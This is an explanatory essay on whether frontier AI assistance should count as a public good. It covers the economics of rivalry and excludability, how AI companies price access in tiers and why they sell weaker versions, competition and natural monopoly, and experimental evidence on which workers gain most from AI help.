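# Should access to frontier AI assistance be treated as a public good?

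## What a public good is, and whether AI assistance is one

AI assistance is the help a person gets from a general-purpose AI model, either through a chatbot such as ChatGPT or through an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. A few companies make frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, and sell their use in access tiers, which differ in price, model and usage limits. Some officials, researchers and AI companies hold that everyone should have this help regardless of what they can pay, and the phrase "public good" comes up often in the debate. AI assistance only partly fits the strict meaning of that phrase in economics.

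A student revising for an exam on a free account may reach the usage limit halfway through the evening and have to wait or use a weaker model. A law firm that pays for the strongest model can have a dozen agents read contracts all night, stopping only when the cost exceeds the benefit. The firm has broken no rule, but the student goes without help that the AI provider is able to supply. The policy question is whether a government should intervene, and how.

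A model of this kind is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. In training, the developer sets these weights by running enormous quantities of text through thousands of specialized chips until the model predicts text well. The developer pays for this once per model. Inference means running the finished model to produce an answer, which uses chip time and electricity on every request. Companies measure and price use in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and an agent running overnight can use millions of them. An assistant therefore has one cost that is fixed however many people use it and another that grows with every request. Much of the confusion about public goods comes from considering only one of these costs.

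### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep people from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives rice as an example of a rival good, since Sally cannot eat a grain that Bob has eaten, and a Bruckner symphony as a non-rival one, since both can enjoy it. A field is excludable because its owner can fence it, but a streetlight is not, because Bob cannot stop one he paid for from shining on his neighbour. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of good.

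| | Somebody can keep people out | Nobody can keep people out |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private goods: food, clothes, a phone | Common-pool goods: fish stocks, groundwater |
| **One person's use leaves as much for others** | Club goods: a cinema showing, a streaming service | Public goods: national defence, street lighting |

Textbooks usually credit this scheme to Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 described a good that everyone enjoys in common, with no person's consumption reducing anyone else's. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces the two-part definition and the table to the economist Richard Musgrave, who arrived at them between 1969 and 1973.

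A good's place in the table doesn't depend on who supplies it. Governments build most roads, but a toll gate can keep drivers off a road and a traffic jam makes it rival. A good's place can also change. Anyone with a receiver could once pick up a radio broadcast, but digital technology now lets broadcasters shut out people who have not paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a suggestion that goods sometimes stay public because a government supplies them free, which leaves businesses no reason to invent a way of charging for them. AI companies have had strong reason to charge, and they control access with accounts, passwords and token meters.

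### When a public good is worth its cost

For a private good the rule of efficiency is simple: make another unit if the person who will use it values it at more than it costs. A unit of a public good serves everybody at once, so the valuations have to be added together. Samuelson set out this condition in the 1954 paper, and Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, treats it as the basic rule for weighing public spending. At the efficient amount of a public good,

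MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where each MB is one person's marginal benefit, meaning how much of other goods that person would give up for a little more of this one, and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying that little more. As long as the sum on the left is the larger, it pays to provide more. For something that either exists or does not, such as a particular model, the rule comes down to whether its total value to everyone exceeds its total cost.

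Suppose a model costs 8 to train and, once the developer has released the weights, anyone can copy and run them at no cost. The model is worth 5 to Ana, 3 to Ben and 1 to Carla, the only people who would use it. None of them would buy it alone, since even Ana would lose 3, but together they value it at 9, so the group is better off by 1 if the model exists. They may still not get it, because each of them can use a released model without contributing, and so does best by claiming to value it little and letting the others pay. Economists call this free riding. A government can get around this by funding the model with a tax, but it doesn't know anyone's true valuation either, and Ana has a reason to understate hers if her tax bill depends on it.

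Suppose instead that the developer keeps the weights and charges for access. At a price of 5, only Ana buys, and revenue is 5. At 3, Ana and Ben buy, and revenue is 6. At 1, all three buy, and revenue is 3. No single price recovers the cost of 8. A developer who can charge Ana nearly 5, Ben nearly 3 and Carla nearly 1 does recover it. This is a real argument for commercial tiers, because in a case like this one the model would not exist commercially without them. Tax funding also has a cost. Bergstrom says Samuelson's rule holds only if the taxes don't distort what people do, and most real taxes do. If collecting 8 costs the economy more than 9 once people have changed how they work and spend, the public project fails as well.

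### Weights, answers and ideas

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) divides AI into five layers: energy, computing power, data, models, and the shared knowledge and tests the field uses to measure progress. These layers do not all belong in the same box of the table, although the example made a model look like one good with one cost.

A model's weights are non-rival because they are a file, and one person's copy takes nothing from another's. But the developer decides whether anybody gets a copy. The leading companies keep the weights of their strongest models on their own machines and sell access to the models' output. This makes the weights a club good, like a film shown only in its owner's cinema. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, comes close to a public good. Its licence may still forbid some uses, but nobody can recall the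 file once thousands of people have it.

Inference, by contrast, depends on computing power, which Garrido-Merchán calls the most clearly rival of the five layers. A chip that is processing the law firm's contracts has less capacity for the student's question. Drawing on earlier work, he adds that computing power is easy to detect, measure and deny to people. The electricity behind it is rival too. Chips can handle many requests at once, so in a quiet hour one more question barely affects other users, like one more car on an empty road. But at busy hours, somebody has to wait or the company has to buy more chips. By both tests, then, users of AI assistance are consuming a private good.

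This changes what Samuelson's rule recommends. Once the model exists, the 8 has been spent and should not affect who gets to use it. If copying and running the model cost nothing, turning Carla away would be a waste. But if a month of answers costs 2 per person to provide and is worth 5 to Ana, 3 to Ben and 1 to Carla, only Ana and Ben are worth serving. The theory of public goods does not imply that a government should give Carla free and unlimited use.

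It might have other reasons for doing so. Carla may value access at 1 because she has little use for an assistant, or because she is poor and has more urgent things to buy. The sum of valuations is the same in either case, because it adds up what people would pay without adjusting for their wealth. Most of the moral case for wider access concerns people who would pay little because they are poor.

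Knowledge fits the strict definition of a public good best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which everyone who knows it can use, from any particular steam engine, which is a private good like a loaf of bread. Similarly, a researcher may spend a large sum on AI inference, which is a private good, and produce a proof or method that becomes a public good once published, unless a patent keeps others from using it. Schooling also has private and public benefits, since a degree belongs to its holder but the whole country gains from an educated population. This reasoning supports public funding for uses of AI whose results spread, such as open research, much more than it supports a general subsidy that pays equally for cancer research and holiday planning.

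Garrido-Merchán would disagree with part of this sorting. He argues that every layer is "subtractable" in some way, meaning that it can run down, because even a dataset or a benchmark needs people to document, host and repair it. He is right that somebody has to do that work, and communities that share such resources need rules about who does it. But upkeep is a cost of supply, like a lighthouse keeper's wage, which does not go up when one more ship sees the light. Who should have access depends on the effect of an extra user, which is close to nil for a published dataset.

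A person whose laptop cannot run a large open-weight model must rent time on somebody else's chips, and is then buying a private good, though probably at a lower price because several companies can offer the same model. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a study for the United Nations University, makes the broader point that a system can carry an open licence and still be out of reach for most people, who lack the data, computing power and expertise to operate it. The study uses yet another definition, taken from the Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body that keeps a register of digital public goods. The Alliance defines one as an openly licensed product that obeys the law, does no harm by design and helps with the UN's development goals. The register held 241 entries at the beginning of 2026. According to the foreword by the university's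 rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, no AI system had yet won formal recognition, though a small number were under tentative review.

### The case for "quasi-public goods"

Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Beyond Private or Public* that large language models are quasi-public goods, which fall between the two categories. A language model can serve millions of people at once at almost no extra cost, but a company can still shut people out, and its use brings benefits and harms to third parties. Zhang and Zhang model a firm that decides how closed to be. Being more closed brings in money now but loses the firm future users, improvements by outsiders and reputation. The firm closes until going further would lose it as much as it gains. Because it ignores the benefits to third parties and what users gain beyond the price they pay, it ends up more closed than would be best for everyone. They propose a subsidy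 for openness equal to the benefit the firm ignores.

This is a sensible account of incentives, and it shows that exclusion is a company's decision. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but withheld those of GPT-4 in 2023. On Zhang and Zhang's index of "publicness", the company's score fell from 0.86 to 0.37 between the two models.

The index is hard to rely on. It averages scores from 0 to 1 for non-rivalry, non-excludability and net benefit to third parties. Meta's downloadable Llama models rank first overall, at 0.767, and Alibaba's downloadable Qwen models rank second, at 0.633. Three services whose makers don't release the weights rank next: Claude at 0.537, Gemini at 0.520 and ChatGPT at 0.383.

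Half of the non-rivalry score depends on how many users a model has, and more users mean a lower score. That makes some sense for a chatbot on a company's own chips, where crowds cause congestion, but not for a downloadable file, because each download leaves just as much for everyone else. Qwen gets the lowest possible mark for load because people had downloaded it 40 million times, while Llama, with 5.1 million downloads, gets nearly the highest. If Qwen had Llama's non-rivalry score, its index score would rise to 0.867 and it would rank first. The index also counts downloads as a benefit to third parties, so they lower one part of a model's score and raise another.

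Zhang and Zhang assumed full marks for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama on capacity, the other half of the score. Their own data weaken this assumption. Software developers could send Gemini 5 requests a minute on the free tier and 1,000 on a paid one, while Claude's limit rose from 50 to 4,000 with the customer's tier. Companies use such limits to ration a rival good, yet the index gives both services full marks. Zhang and Zhang also misread their results, attributing Llama's first place to an exceptionally high score for third-party benefits when Llama scored 0.55 on that measure and Qwen scored 0.60.

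They checked whether the ranking depends on weighting the three scores equally, and found that the two downloadable models came out on top in more than 95 per cent of the variations they tried. Changing the weights cannot reveal a mistake within a score. The gap between downloadable and closed models survives the corrections above, largely because the scoring rules give a proprietary licence 0, a restricted one 0.5 and an open one 1. The remaining finding is that it is harder to exclude people from a file on the internet than from a rented service, which few people would have disputed. Benefits to third parties also don't turn a private good into a public one. Honey is still a private good even though the beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door. Such benefits can justify a subsidy, but its size depends on how large they are.

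### What people usually mean by the phrase

Most advocates of public access to AI mean that everyone ought to have it, not that it is non-rival. Later economists call goods of this kind merit goods, a category that Musgrave also introduced. According to Desmarais-Tremblay's *A genealogy of the concept of merit wants*, Musgrave needed this second category in 1959 because the strict definition of public goods left out much of what governments do. Markets can sell hospital care, housing and elementary schooling, since sellers can turn away people who do not pay, but governments provide them anyway because they believe people should have them.

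Musgrave openly said that the purpose was "to correct individual choice", and other economists objected for that reason. James Buchanan and Charles McLure argued that a theory basing public policy on people's preferences cannot justify overriding them. Their objection is strong when someone would rather have money than an AI assistant. It is weaker when someone wants an assistant and cannot afford one, but an advocate must then explain why the government should provide AI assistance instead of cash. The best answers, which evidence could support or refute, are that assistance helps people other than the recipient, or that people cannot judge its value before trying it.

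Other advocates borrow from the history of telephones, water and power. The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that campaigns for publicly funded AI, wants everyone to have access to essential capabilities, either free or at cost. It also wants the public to have ultimate control over how AI develops, and permanent public funding so that no company can later take private control of the results. It proposes both public utilities and public options. A public option is a service that a state runs or commissions and that people may use instead of a private one. *Can AI be a public utility?* (Han, 2026) reports that commentators have lately used "public utility" for South Korea's free national AI service. These terms imply quite different duties for a government that acts on them, although people use them as if they were interchangeable.

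| Term | Idea behind it | What a government would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Public good, in the strict sense | One person's use leaves as much for others and nobody can shut people out | Pay for things that everyone can then use freely, such as open weights or published research |
| Merit good | People should have it, whatever they would pay | Subsidize or supply it, and justify giving AI use instead of money |
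| Universal service | Everyone gets a basic level at an affordable price | Define the basic level, revise it as models improve, and find someone to cover customers who cost more than they pay |
| Right | Each person has a claim to it | Meet the claim in lean budget years too, and give people a way to enforce it |
| Public utility | It is an essential service under public rules | Supervise prices and oblige suppliers to serve everyone, or own the supplier |
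| Public option | A state service stands beside the private ones | Run or commission an assistant, and keep it good enough that people choose it |

A government could take on several of these duties at once, and the cheapest need not involve giving anyone an account. Paying for the release of one good open-weight model is a one-time expense, whereas universal service costs money every month because inference is rival and someone must pay for the chips.

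### A useful assistant, or the best one

The terms in the table don't specify how good the assistance has to be. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Lehane (2025), writing as OpenAI's head of policy, argued that access to AI should be a right, but that this "does not mean unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". He meant access to useful free tools, and noted that most of OpenAI's users were already on free tiers. OpenAI would have to do little to provide this kind of access. It took the same position in an April 2026 policy paper, writing that taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models" (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*).

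One claim is that everyone should have an assistant good enough to be useful. A separate claim is that everyone should have equal access to the frontier, so that neither income nor employer decides who works with the strongest model. People can accept the first claim without the second. The reason for guaranteeing a minimum is that people need help, and someone who has enough help to understand a tenancy agreement has it regardless of what others have. The reason for equal access is that a weaker assistant can put people at a disadvantage against those with a stronger one. If a tenant goes to court with a free assistant and the landlord's lawyers have a far stronger one, raising the minimum may leave the tenant just as likely to lose.

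Guaranteeing a floor and guaranteeing equal access differ in cost because inference is a private good. A government can meet a floor with a cheaper or older model and a limit on use, and let anyone who wants more pay for it. Equality at the frontier would require the government to buy everyone each new model on release, in amounts that match what the heaviest users buy for themselves, or else to stop those users from buying more. An advocate of a floor must show that an assistant helps people who would otherwise have none, while equal access also requires evidence that the difference between the free model and the best one is large enough to change a student's exam result or the outcome of a tenant's court case.

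## How companies divide access by price

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide how much worse a free assistant is than the best one, and all three changed their terms in the second half of 2026. Each makes models in several sizes. OpenAI's, from smallest to largest, are Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra, and Anthropic's are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Google has Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro, with Gemini 4 Argon as its strongest model. Larger models generally handle hard tasks better but need more computing power, so the companies limit their use the most. The table shows the main subscriptions for individuals in early December 2026.

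| | Free | Cheapest paid tier | About $20 a month | Top tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT (OpenAI)** | Luna, unlimited text chat, ads in some countries | Go, $8: still Luna, with more files and images | Plus, $20: Sol, and a little Astra | Pro, $100, $200 or $500: more Astra, and the fastest mode at $500 |
| **Claude (Anthropic)** | Sonnet and Haiku | None | Pro, $20: adds Opus and agents, with Fable at extra cost | Max, $100: five times Pro's use, including some Fable. Ultra: ten times Pro's weekly use |
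| **Gemini (Google)** | Flash-Lite | AI Plus, $4.99: twice the free limit | AI Pro, $19.99: four times the free limit | AI Ultra, £79.99 or £189.99: 5 or 20 times AI Pro's limit |

### What a subscription buys

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, a free ChatGPT account includes unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna, subject to safeguards against abuse, but has separate limits on file uploads, images, voice and data analysis. Luna is the smallest model in its family, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), though free users can press a "Think" button to give it more time on a hard question.

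Free users face tighter limits on long tasks and on tasks they want an agent to do. According to the November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Pricing* page, a free user can enter about 12 pages of text at a time and cannot schedule tasks. Free users get limited use of OpenAI's two agents, Codex for programming and ChatGPT Work for office tasks. Anthropic lets free users search the web and create files with Sonnet, but reserves Opus, Fable, its Research feature and its coding agent, Claude Code, for paying users. Google used to give free users some access to stronger models, but Mehta (2026) reported in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* that from 9 October they would have only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

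The cheapest subscriptions mostly raise usage limits without adding stronger models. ChatGPT Go raises the limits on files, images and data analysis, but according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* its reasoning mode runs on Luna and the plan excludes GPT-5.6 Sol. Stronger models start at about $20 a month, the price of ChatGPT Plus (Lindy, *ChatGPT pricing*, 2026) and Google AI Pro (9to5Google), but subscribers can use them only in small amounts. OpenAI estimates in *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* that a Plus subscriber can send Astra 5 to 45 messages in five hours, compared with 350 to 3,000 for GPT-6 Luna. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Claude's Pro allowance includes Opus, but Pro subscribers pay separately for any use of Fable. Subscribers to the $100 Max plan get a much larger weekly allowance and can use up to half of it on Fable.

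Google's AI Pro plan has a usage limit four times the free one, and its most expensive AI Ultra plan allows 20 times as much as AI Pro, or 80 times the free limit. Anthropic gives Max and Ultra subscribers priority at busy times, so free and Pro users wait longer when computing capacity is short.

Many people's employers choose their tier. Anthropic sells businesses a standard seat for $20 to $25 a month and a premium seat, with five times the usage, for $100 to $125. OpenAI limits messages to GPT-6 Pro, the version of Astra in its chat window, to 15 a month on a standard business seat and 50 a week on a premium seat. If a manager gives two colleagues different seats, one can send about 14 times as many messages to the strongest model as the other.

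Outside subscriptions, customers pay by the token and can spend as much as they like. For a million tokens of input, the text a model reads, OpenAI charges large companies $10 on GPT-6 Astra, $2 on GPT-6 Sol and $0.10 on GPT-6 Luna. Output, the text a model writes, costs five times as much on each model. An agent that reads 5 million tokens of contracts and writes half a million would therefore cost $75 to run on Astra, $15 on Sol and $0.75 on Luna. Rereading the same text can be cheaper, while the fastest mode would raise the Astra bill to $450.

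OpenAI offers developers the same basic rates, so a person with some technical skill can buy a single answer from Astra for a few cents. Buying a single answer is harder in the ordinary apps. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* says that a paying subscriber who reaches a limit can buy usage credits to continue, but a free user would have to subscribe first. Being able to pay doesn't guarantee access to every model, because companies withhold some for safety reasons or sell them only to approved customers.

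### Why a company sells a weaker version

Economists call this practice versioning. A seller who cannot tell which customers would pay more offers several versions of a product and lets customers sort themselves. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) shows that a monopolist would offer the customers who care most about quality the version that is best for them given what it costs to make. It would make the other versions worse than they should be, so that those customers are not tempted to trade down.

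In a hypothetical example, a company has five potential customers, one professional and four students. The professional values a month of the full version at $200 and a month of the basic one at $30. Each student values them at $25 and $10. Serving one person costs the company $15 for the full version and $2 for the basic one.

If the company sells only the full version, it earns the most by charging $200. Only the professional buys at that price, and the company earns $185. To sell the full version to the students as well, it would have to charge everyone $25, and it would earn only $10 from each of the five people, or $50 in total.

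Now the company adds the basic version at $10. The students buy it, and the company earns $8 from each of them after costs. But the professional could also buy the basic version and be $20 better off, so the company can charge no more than $180 for the full version, which would leave the professional equally well off. It earns $165 from the professional and $32 from the students, for a total of $197.

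| What the company offers | Company's profit | Professional's gain | Students' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version only, at $200 | $185 | $0 | $0 | $185 |
| Basic at $10, full at $180 | $197 | $20 | $0 | $217 |
| Full version only, at $25 | $50 | $175 | $0 | $225 |

The company and the professional are both better off with tiers than with the single high price. Students get a service they would otherwise lack, although in this example they pay all that it is worth to them. The full version is worth $10 more to a student than it costs to provide, and the basic version is worth $8 more, so society still loses $2 for each student on the basic tier. It would lose $10 for each student shut out.

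A law against weaker tiers would make things worse in this example, because the company would go back to charging $200. A $25 price cap would produce the largest total if the model already existed. If the model had cost $100 a month to develop, a company earning $50 would not have built it.

The company also has a reason to keep the basic version poor. Suppose it could improve that version, at a cost of $7, so that students valued it at $16 and the professional at $80. Each student would then get a product worth $9 more than it costs to provide, up from $8. But the professional would gain $64 by buying it at $16, so the company would have to cut the price of the full version to $136. Its total profit would fall from $197 to $157, so it leaves the basic version as it is. This is a simple case of Mussa and Rosen's result, and it gives advocates of public provision a real argument, because a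 company may hold back a better cheap assistant even when the improvement is worth its cost.

The company will also offer the basic tier only if enough people want it. The tier reduces revenue from the professional by $20 and brings in $8 per student, so with two students instead of four the company would drop it. If the basic tier were free, the professional could get $30 of value for nothing, so the company could charge at most $170 for the full version. It would then need $9.50 per student from another source to do as well as it did by selling only the full version. Advertising can provide this money. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Go* that ads would help it keep ChatGPT available at free and affordable prices, while Plus and the plans above it would stay ad-free. Free users may also be valuable as future subscribers.

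A discount for students would work better than a weaker product. If the company could check who was a student, it could sell them the full version at $25 and still charge the professional $200. It would earn $225 and waste nothing. But Anthropic says in *What is the Pro plan?* that it has no standard discounts for individuals. Country is easier to check than income, and OpenAI has used it. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI first tried ChatGPT Go in India, at about $4.40 a month, before launching it in the United States at $8.

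Some companies have damaged a finished product to make the cheap version. In *Damaged Goods* (1996), Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee described an IBM laser printer that was identical to a more expensive model, except that IBM had added instructions that halved its printing speed by making it pause. They also showed that such damage can leave everyone at least as well off, as the tiers do in the example, because the company might otherwise sell no cheap version.

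AI tiers are only partly like the printer. GPT-5.6 Luna is a different product from Astra and much cheaper, with OpenAI charging businesses a fiftieth as much for input. Limits on long agent runs also save real computing power. Other restrictions save very little. Anthropic allows free users five "projects", which are folders for related chats and files, and gives subscribers as many as they want. A sixth folder costs almost nothing, so the limit mainly makes the paid plan more attractive. The limits on ChatGPT's voice feature both save computing power and encourage upgrades. OpenAI's *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések* (2026), the Hungarian edition of its release notes, lists three hours a day with a small voice model for Go subscribers, three hours with the full model for Plus subscribers, and unlimited use for people on the $200 plan. A regulator who wanted to improve free tiers without raising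 costs much would look for limits like the one on folders, but the important limits, on models and agents, are mostly expensive to lift.

### The case that the market is widening access

The companies have widened access to basic assistance without any law requiring it. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed limited messages for free users. In August, the company gave them unlimited text chats and the "Think" button, as it announced in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. Google cut the price of its cheapest plan from $7.99 to $4.99 in June and doubled the storage (Ahmed, 2026, *Google AI Plus Just Got A Welcomed Upgrade*).

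People seem to value generative AI far more than they pay for it. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) estimated its consumer surplus, the value to users beyond the price. They asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up these tools for a month, and the average answer was $98. Across 82 million users and twelve months, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024. This question is better for studying access than asking what people would pay, because a poor person's answer does not depend on having the money. But people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the figure is probably high. It also covers only people who already use AI, and does not measure how much a free user would gain from a stronger model.

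Prices for a given level of ability have fallen fast. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, compare OpenAI's o3, at $10 per million input tokens, with the more capable GPT-5, which launched at $1.25 in August 2025. OpenAI had already cut o3 to $2 before that launch, however. More recently, it priced GPT-6 Sol at half the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same job, as OpenAI reports of its November releases in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

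The price of the best model has not fallen in the same way. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens when it was new, and GPT-6 Astra costs $10. A government would spend less each year to guarantee everyone the 2025 level of assistance, but it might have to spend more to guarantee everyone the frontier.

Open-weight models put pressure on prices because any company with enough chips can run them and sell access. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on a collection of benchmarks. He put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Such short lags limit how long a company can charge a premium for any particular ability.

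### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Whether this competition will last is the subject of Goldstein and Salib's essay, which answers two legal scholars, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman. An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. If C is the cost of producing a quantity, then

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for any way of dividing the output between two firms. Railways are the classic case, because a second track between the same towns doubles the largest expense. Narechania and Sitaraman see the same pattern in AI. Training is expensive and each answer is cheap, so the firm with the most users has the lowest average cost. Those users also generate data that improve the model and attract more users. They want governments to act before one or a few firms are entrenched, by regulating prices, for instance, or by financing a public option.

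Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market they open up. They put the training of GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, a year of inference at around $5 billion, and OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 at more than $13 billion. A market of that size has room for several firms to cover the cost of training. Better methods also halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months, so a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $125 million to match two years later. Their main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that spent just over $5 million training V3. V3 is a better model than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million.

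They argue that companies now improve models mainly by having them practise in artificial environments where a program can check the answers. Engineers build those environments, so data from a billion users matters less than it did for social networks. They conclude that governments should do nothing about market power for now, partly because companies invest in innovation in the hope of some monopoly profit.

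Their case against a single permanent winner is persuasive, and the open-weight lag has, if anything, shortened since they wrote. But some of the figures make it look stronger than it is. The $5 million for V3 leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible, as they acknowledge, although they add that later entrants can copy the method. A company that wants to stay at the frontier also has to pay for training again every few months, so the $1 billion is closer to a recurring cost than an entry fee. That favours firms with very large revenues or very patient investors.

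Goldstein and Salib concede that a leading company can still charge monopoly prices for capabilities that no open-weight model matches. Competition from companies behind the leader makes capabilities that were recently at the frontier cheap, so a policy of guaranteeing everyone a useful assistant can rely largely on that competition. But competition does little for someone who needs the strongest model today because an opponent in court has it.

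### Chips, bills and shrinking allowances

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing, where scarcity matters, out of their analysis. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, point to Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips, the small number of companies that make leading models, and the operating systems and office software people use to reach them. A good, cheap new assistant may still fail because a rival controls the phone or word processor it needs to appear in.

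Their main contribution is a mathematical model of a country that imports AI from a powerful foreign supplier. The supplier can charge an access fee, like a subscription, and a usage fee, like a price per token. Usage fees make each unit of output more expensive for the businesses that use AI, and they pass this on to customers. Access fees work through the number of businesses. If businesses can enter the market freely, they do so until each one's sales just cover its costs, which happens when

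sales per firm = μ/(μ − 1) × (F + φ)

where F is a firm's other fixed costs, φ is the access fee, and μ is its price divided by its cost per unit. If firms charge 25 per cent above unit cost, μ is 1.25, and each needs sales of five times its fixed costs. Suppose customers spend 100 in total and F is 2. With no access fee, each firm needs sales of 10 and the market supports ten firms. An access fee of 2 raises the sales each one needs to 20, and only five survive. Customers have less choice, and the fees leave the country.

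Athey and Scott Morton find that capping one fee leads the supplier to raise the other, so a regulator would have to control both. But they assume the supplier is a monopolist, and Goldstein and Salib dispute that assumption. With several suppliers and good open-weight models, both fees should be lower. The model therefore better describes what a country would lose if competition failed than what it is losing now.

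The best recent evidence on whether competition or limited computing capacity has more effect on access comes from Anthropic, and it is mixed. In July 2026 the company planned to remove Claude Fable 5, then its best public model, from its subscriptions and sell it only by the token. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the plan to worries about capacity, and its reversal to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and perhaps Kimi 3. However, only the more expensive plans kept the model. *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, in The Decoder, reports that regular limits fell by a third when a bonus period ended, and that Max subscribers could use Fable for half of what was left. People on the $20 plan received a single $100 credit and then had to pay by the token.

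People who pay by the token may see their bills rise even as prices fall. A short question to Astra, with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out, costs about three and a half cents. The night of contract reading described earlier costs as much as 2,100 such questions, or nearly four months of ChatGPT Plus. If the price of a token halves but a person moves from chatting to running agents and uses ten times as many tokens, the bill goes up fivefold. People paying for themselves are the most likely to give up at that point.

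Other allowances shrank in the autumn. OpenAI reduced the usage included in its $200 plan without lowering the price, which its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* attributes to "increasingly efficient models". If a more efficient model does the same work with less of the allowance, subscribers may lose little. The allowance on Google's most expensive plan may have shrunk too. McNeal (2026), in *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits*, reports subscribers' complaints about a drop after 1 December, though the 40% figure comes from users, not Google. Buyers who welcomed the $4.99 price of AI Plus in June lost access to Gemini 3.1 Pro four months later.

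Free users have the least protection against such changes. Under OpenAI's free-tier terms, the default model and limits can change over time, and Anthropic reserves the right to change its prices and plans at its discretion. OpenAI improved its free tier in August, and Google made its own worse in October. A teacher who had planned a term's lessons around the stronger free version of Gemini would have had four days' notice from press reports.

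## Who gains most from AI help: evidence by skill and education

Researchers have found that giving everyone the same AI assistant can narrow the gap between strong and weak workers or widen it. Suppose one clerk writes 10 reports a month and another writes 20. If the assistant lets the first clerk write 8 more and the second 4 more, the gap shrinks from 10 reports to 6. If it lets the first write 2 more and the second 8 more, the gap grows to 16. The slower clerk is still better off in the second case, so a subsidy might be worth its cost, but a government could not defend it as a way of reducing inequality.

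### The early experiments

In the best-known early experiments, weaker workers gained most. In one, published by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in 2023, 444 college-educated professionals did writing tasks with or without ChatGPT. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and reports that people with ChatGPT finished sooner and wrote better by about 0.45 standard deviations (SD), and that those who had started out weaker improved most. The SD measures how spread out scores are, which lets researchers compare tests that use different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.45 SD moves someone from the middle of the group to above two-thirds of it.

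Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that AI could do well, the quality of work rose by about 43 per cent among the weaker consultants and 17 per cent among the stronger ones. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. On average, the workers resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, but the increase was at least 30 per cent for novices and less skilled workers and close to zero for the most experienced.

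A newer experiment in customer service shows that a gap can also narrow because the best workers get worse. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe their work with the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which gave randomly selected chat staff an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested replies. On average, staff with the assistant finished chats faster and got higher ratings, though customers came back with the same problem about as often as before. Weaker staff improved most, but the assistant lowered the ratings of the top fifth, and more of their customers came back within three days.

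Alibaba's staff handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant spent longer away from each customer. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked. Staff could ignore its suggestions, so even good workers may not notice when an assistant makes their work worse.

### An experiment across education levels

Most of these studies tested people whom employers had already selected. A consulting firm hires graduates with similar records, so its weakest consultant writes much better than many people a universal scheme would serve. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited people outside any firm. Their 1,174 participants were Argentines aged 25 to 45. The 520 in the less educated group had finished secondary school and completed less than half of a degree course, if any. The 654 in the more educated group had completed more than half of one.

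Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. An attached report gave the necessary facts in text, a chart and a table. Participants had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution, and could earn up to about $18 in supermarket vouchers for doing it well. About half, chosen at random, also had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in a chat window on the same page.

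Access to the assistant raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.242 SD and those of more educated participants by 0.834 SD. Without it, the more educated group led by 0.548 SD. Its lead with the assistant is therefore

0.548 + 0.834 − 1.242 = 0.140

or 0.139 before rounding. Dividing the reduction by the original lead, (0.548 − 0.139) / 0.548, gives the share of the gap that AI closed, about 75 per cent.

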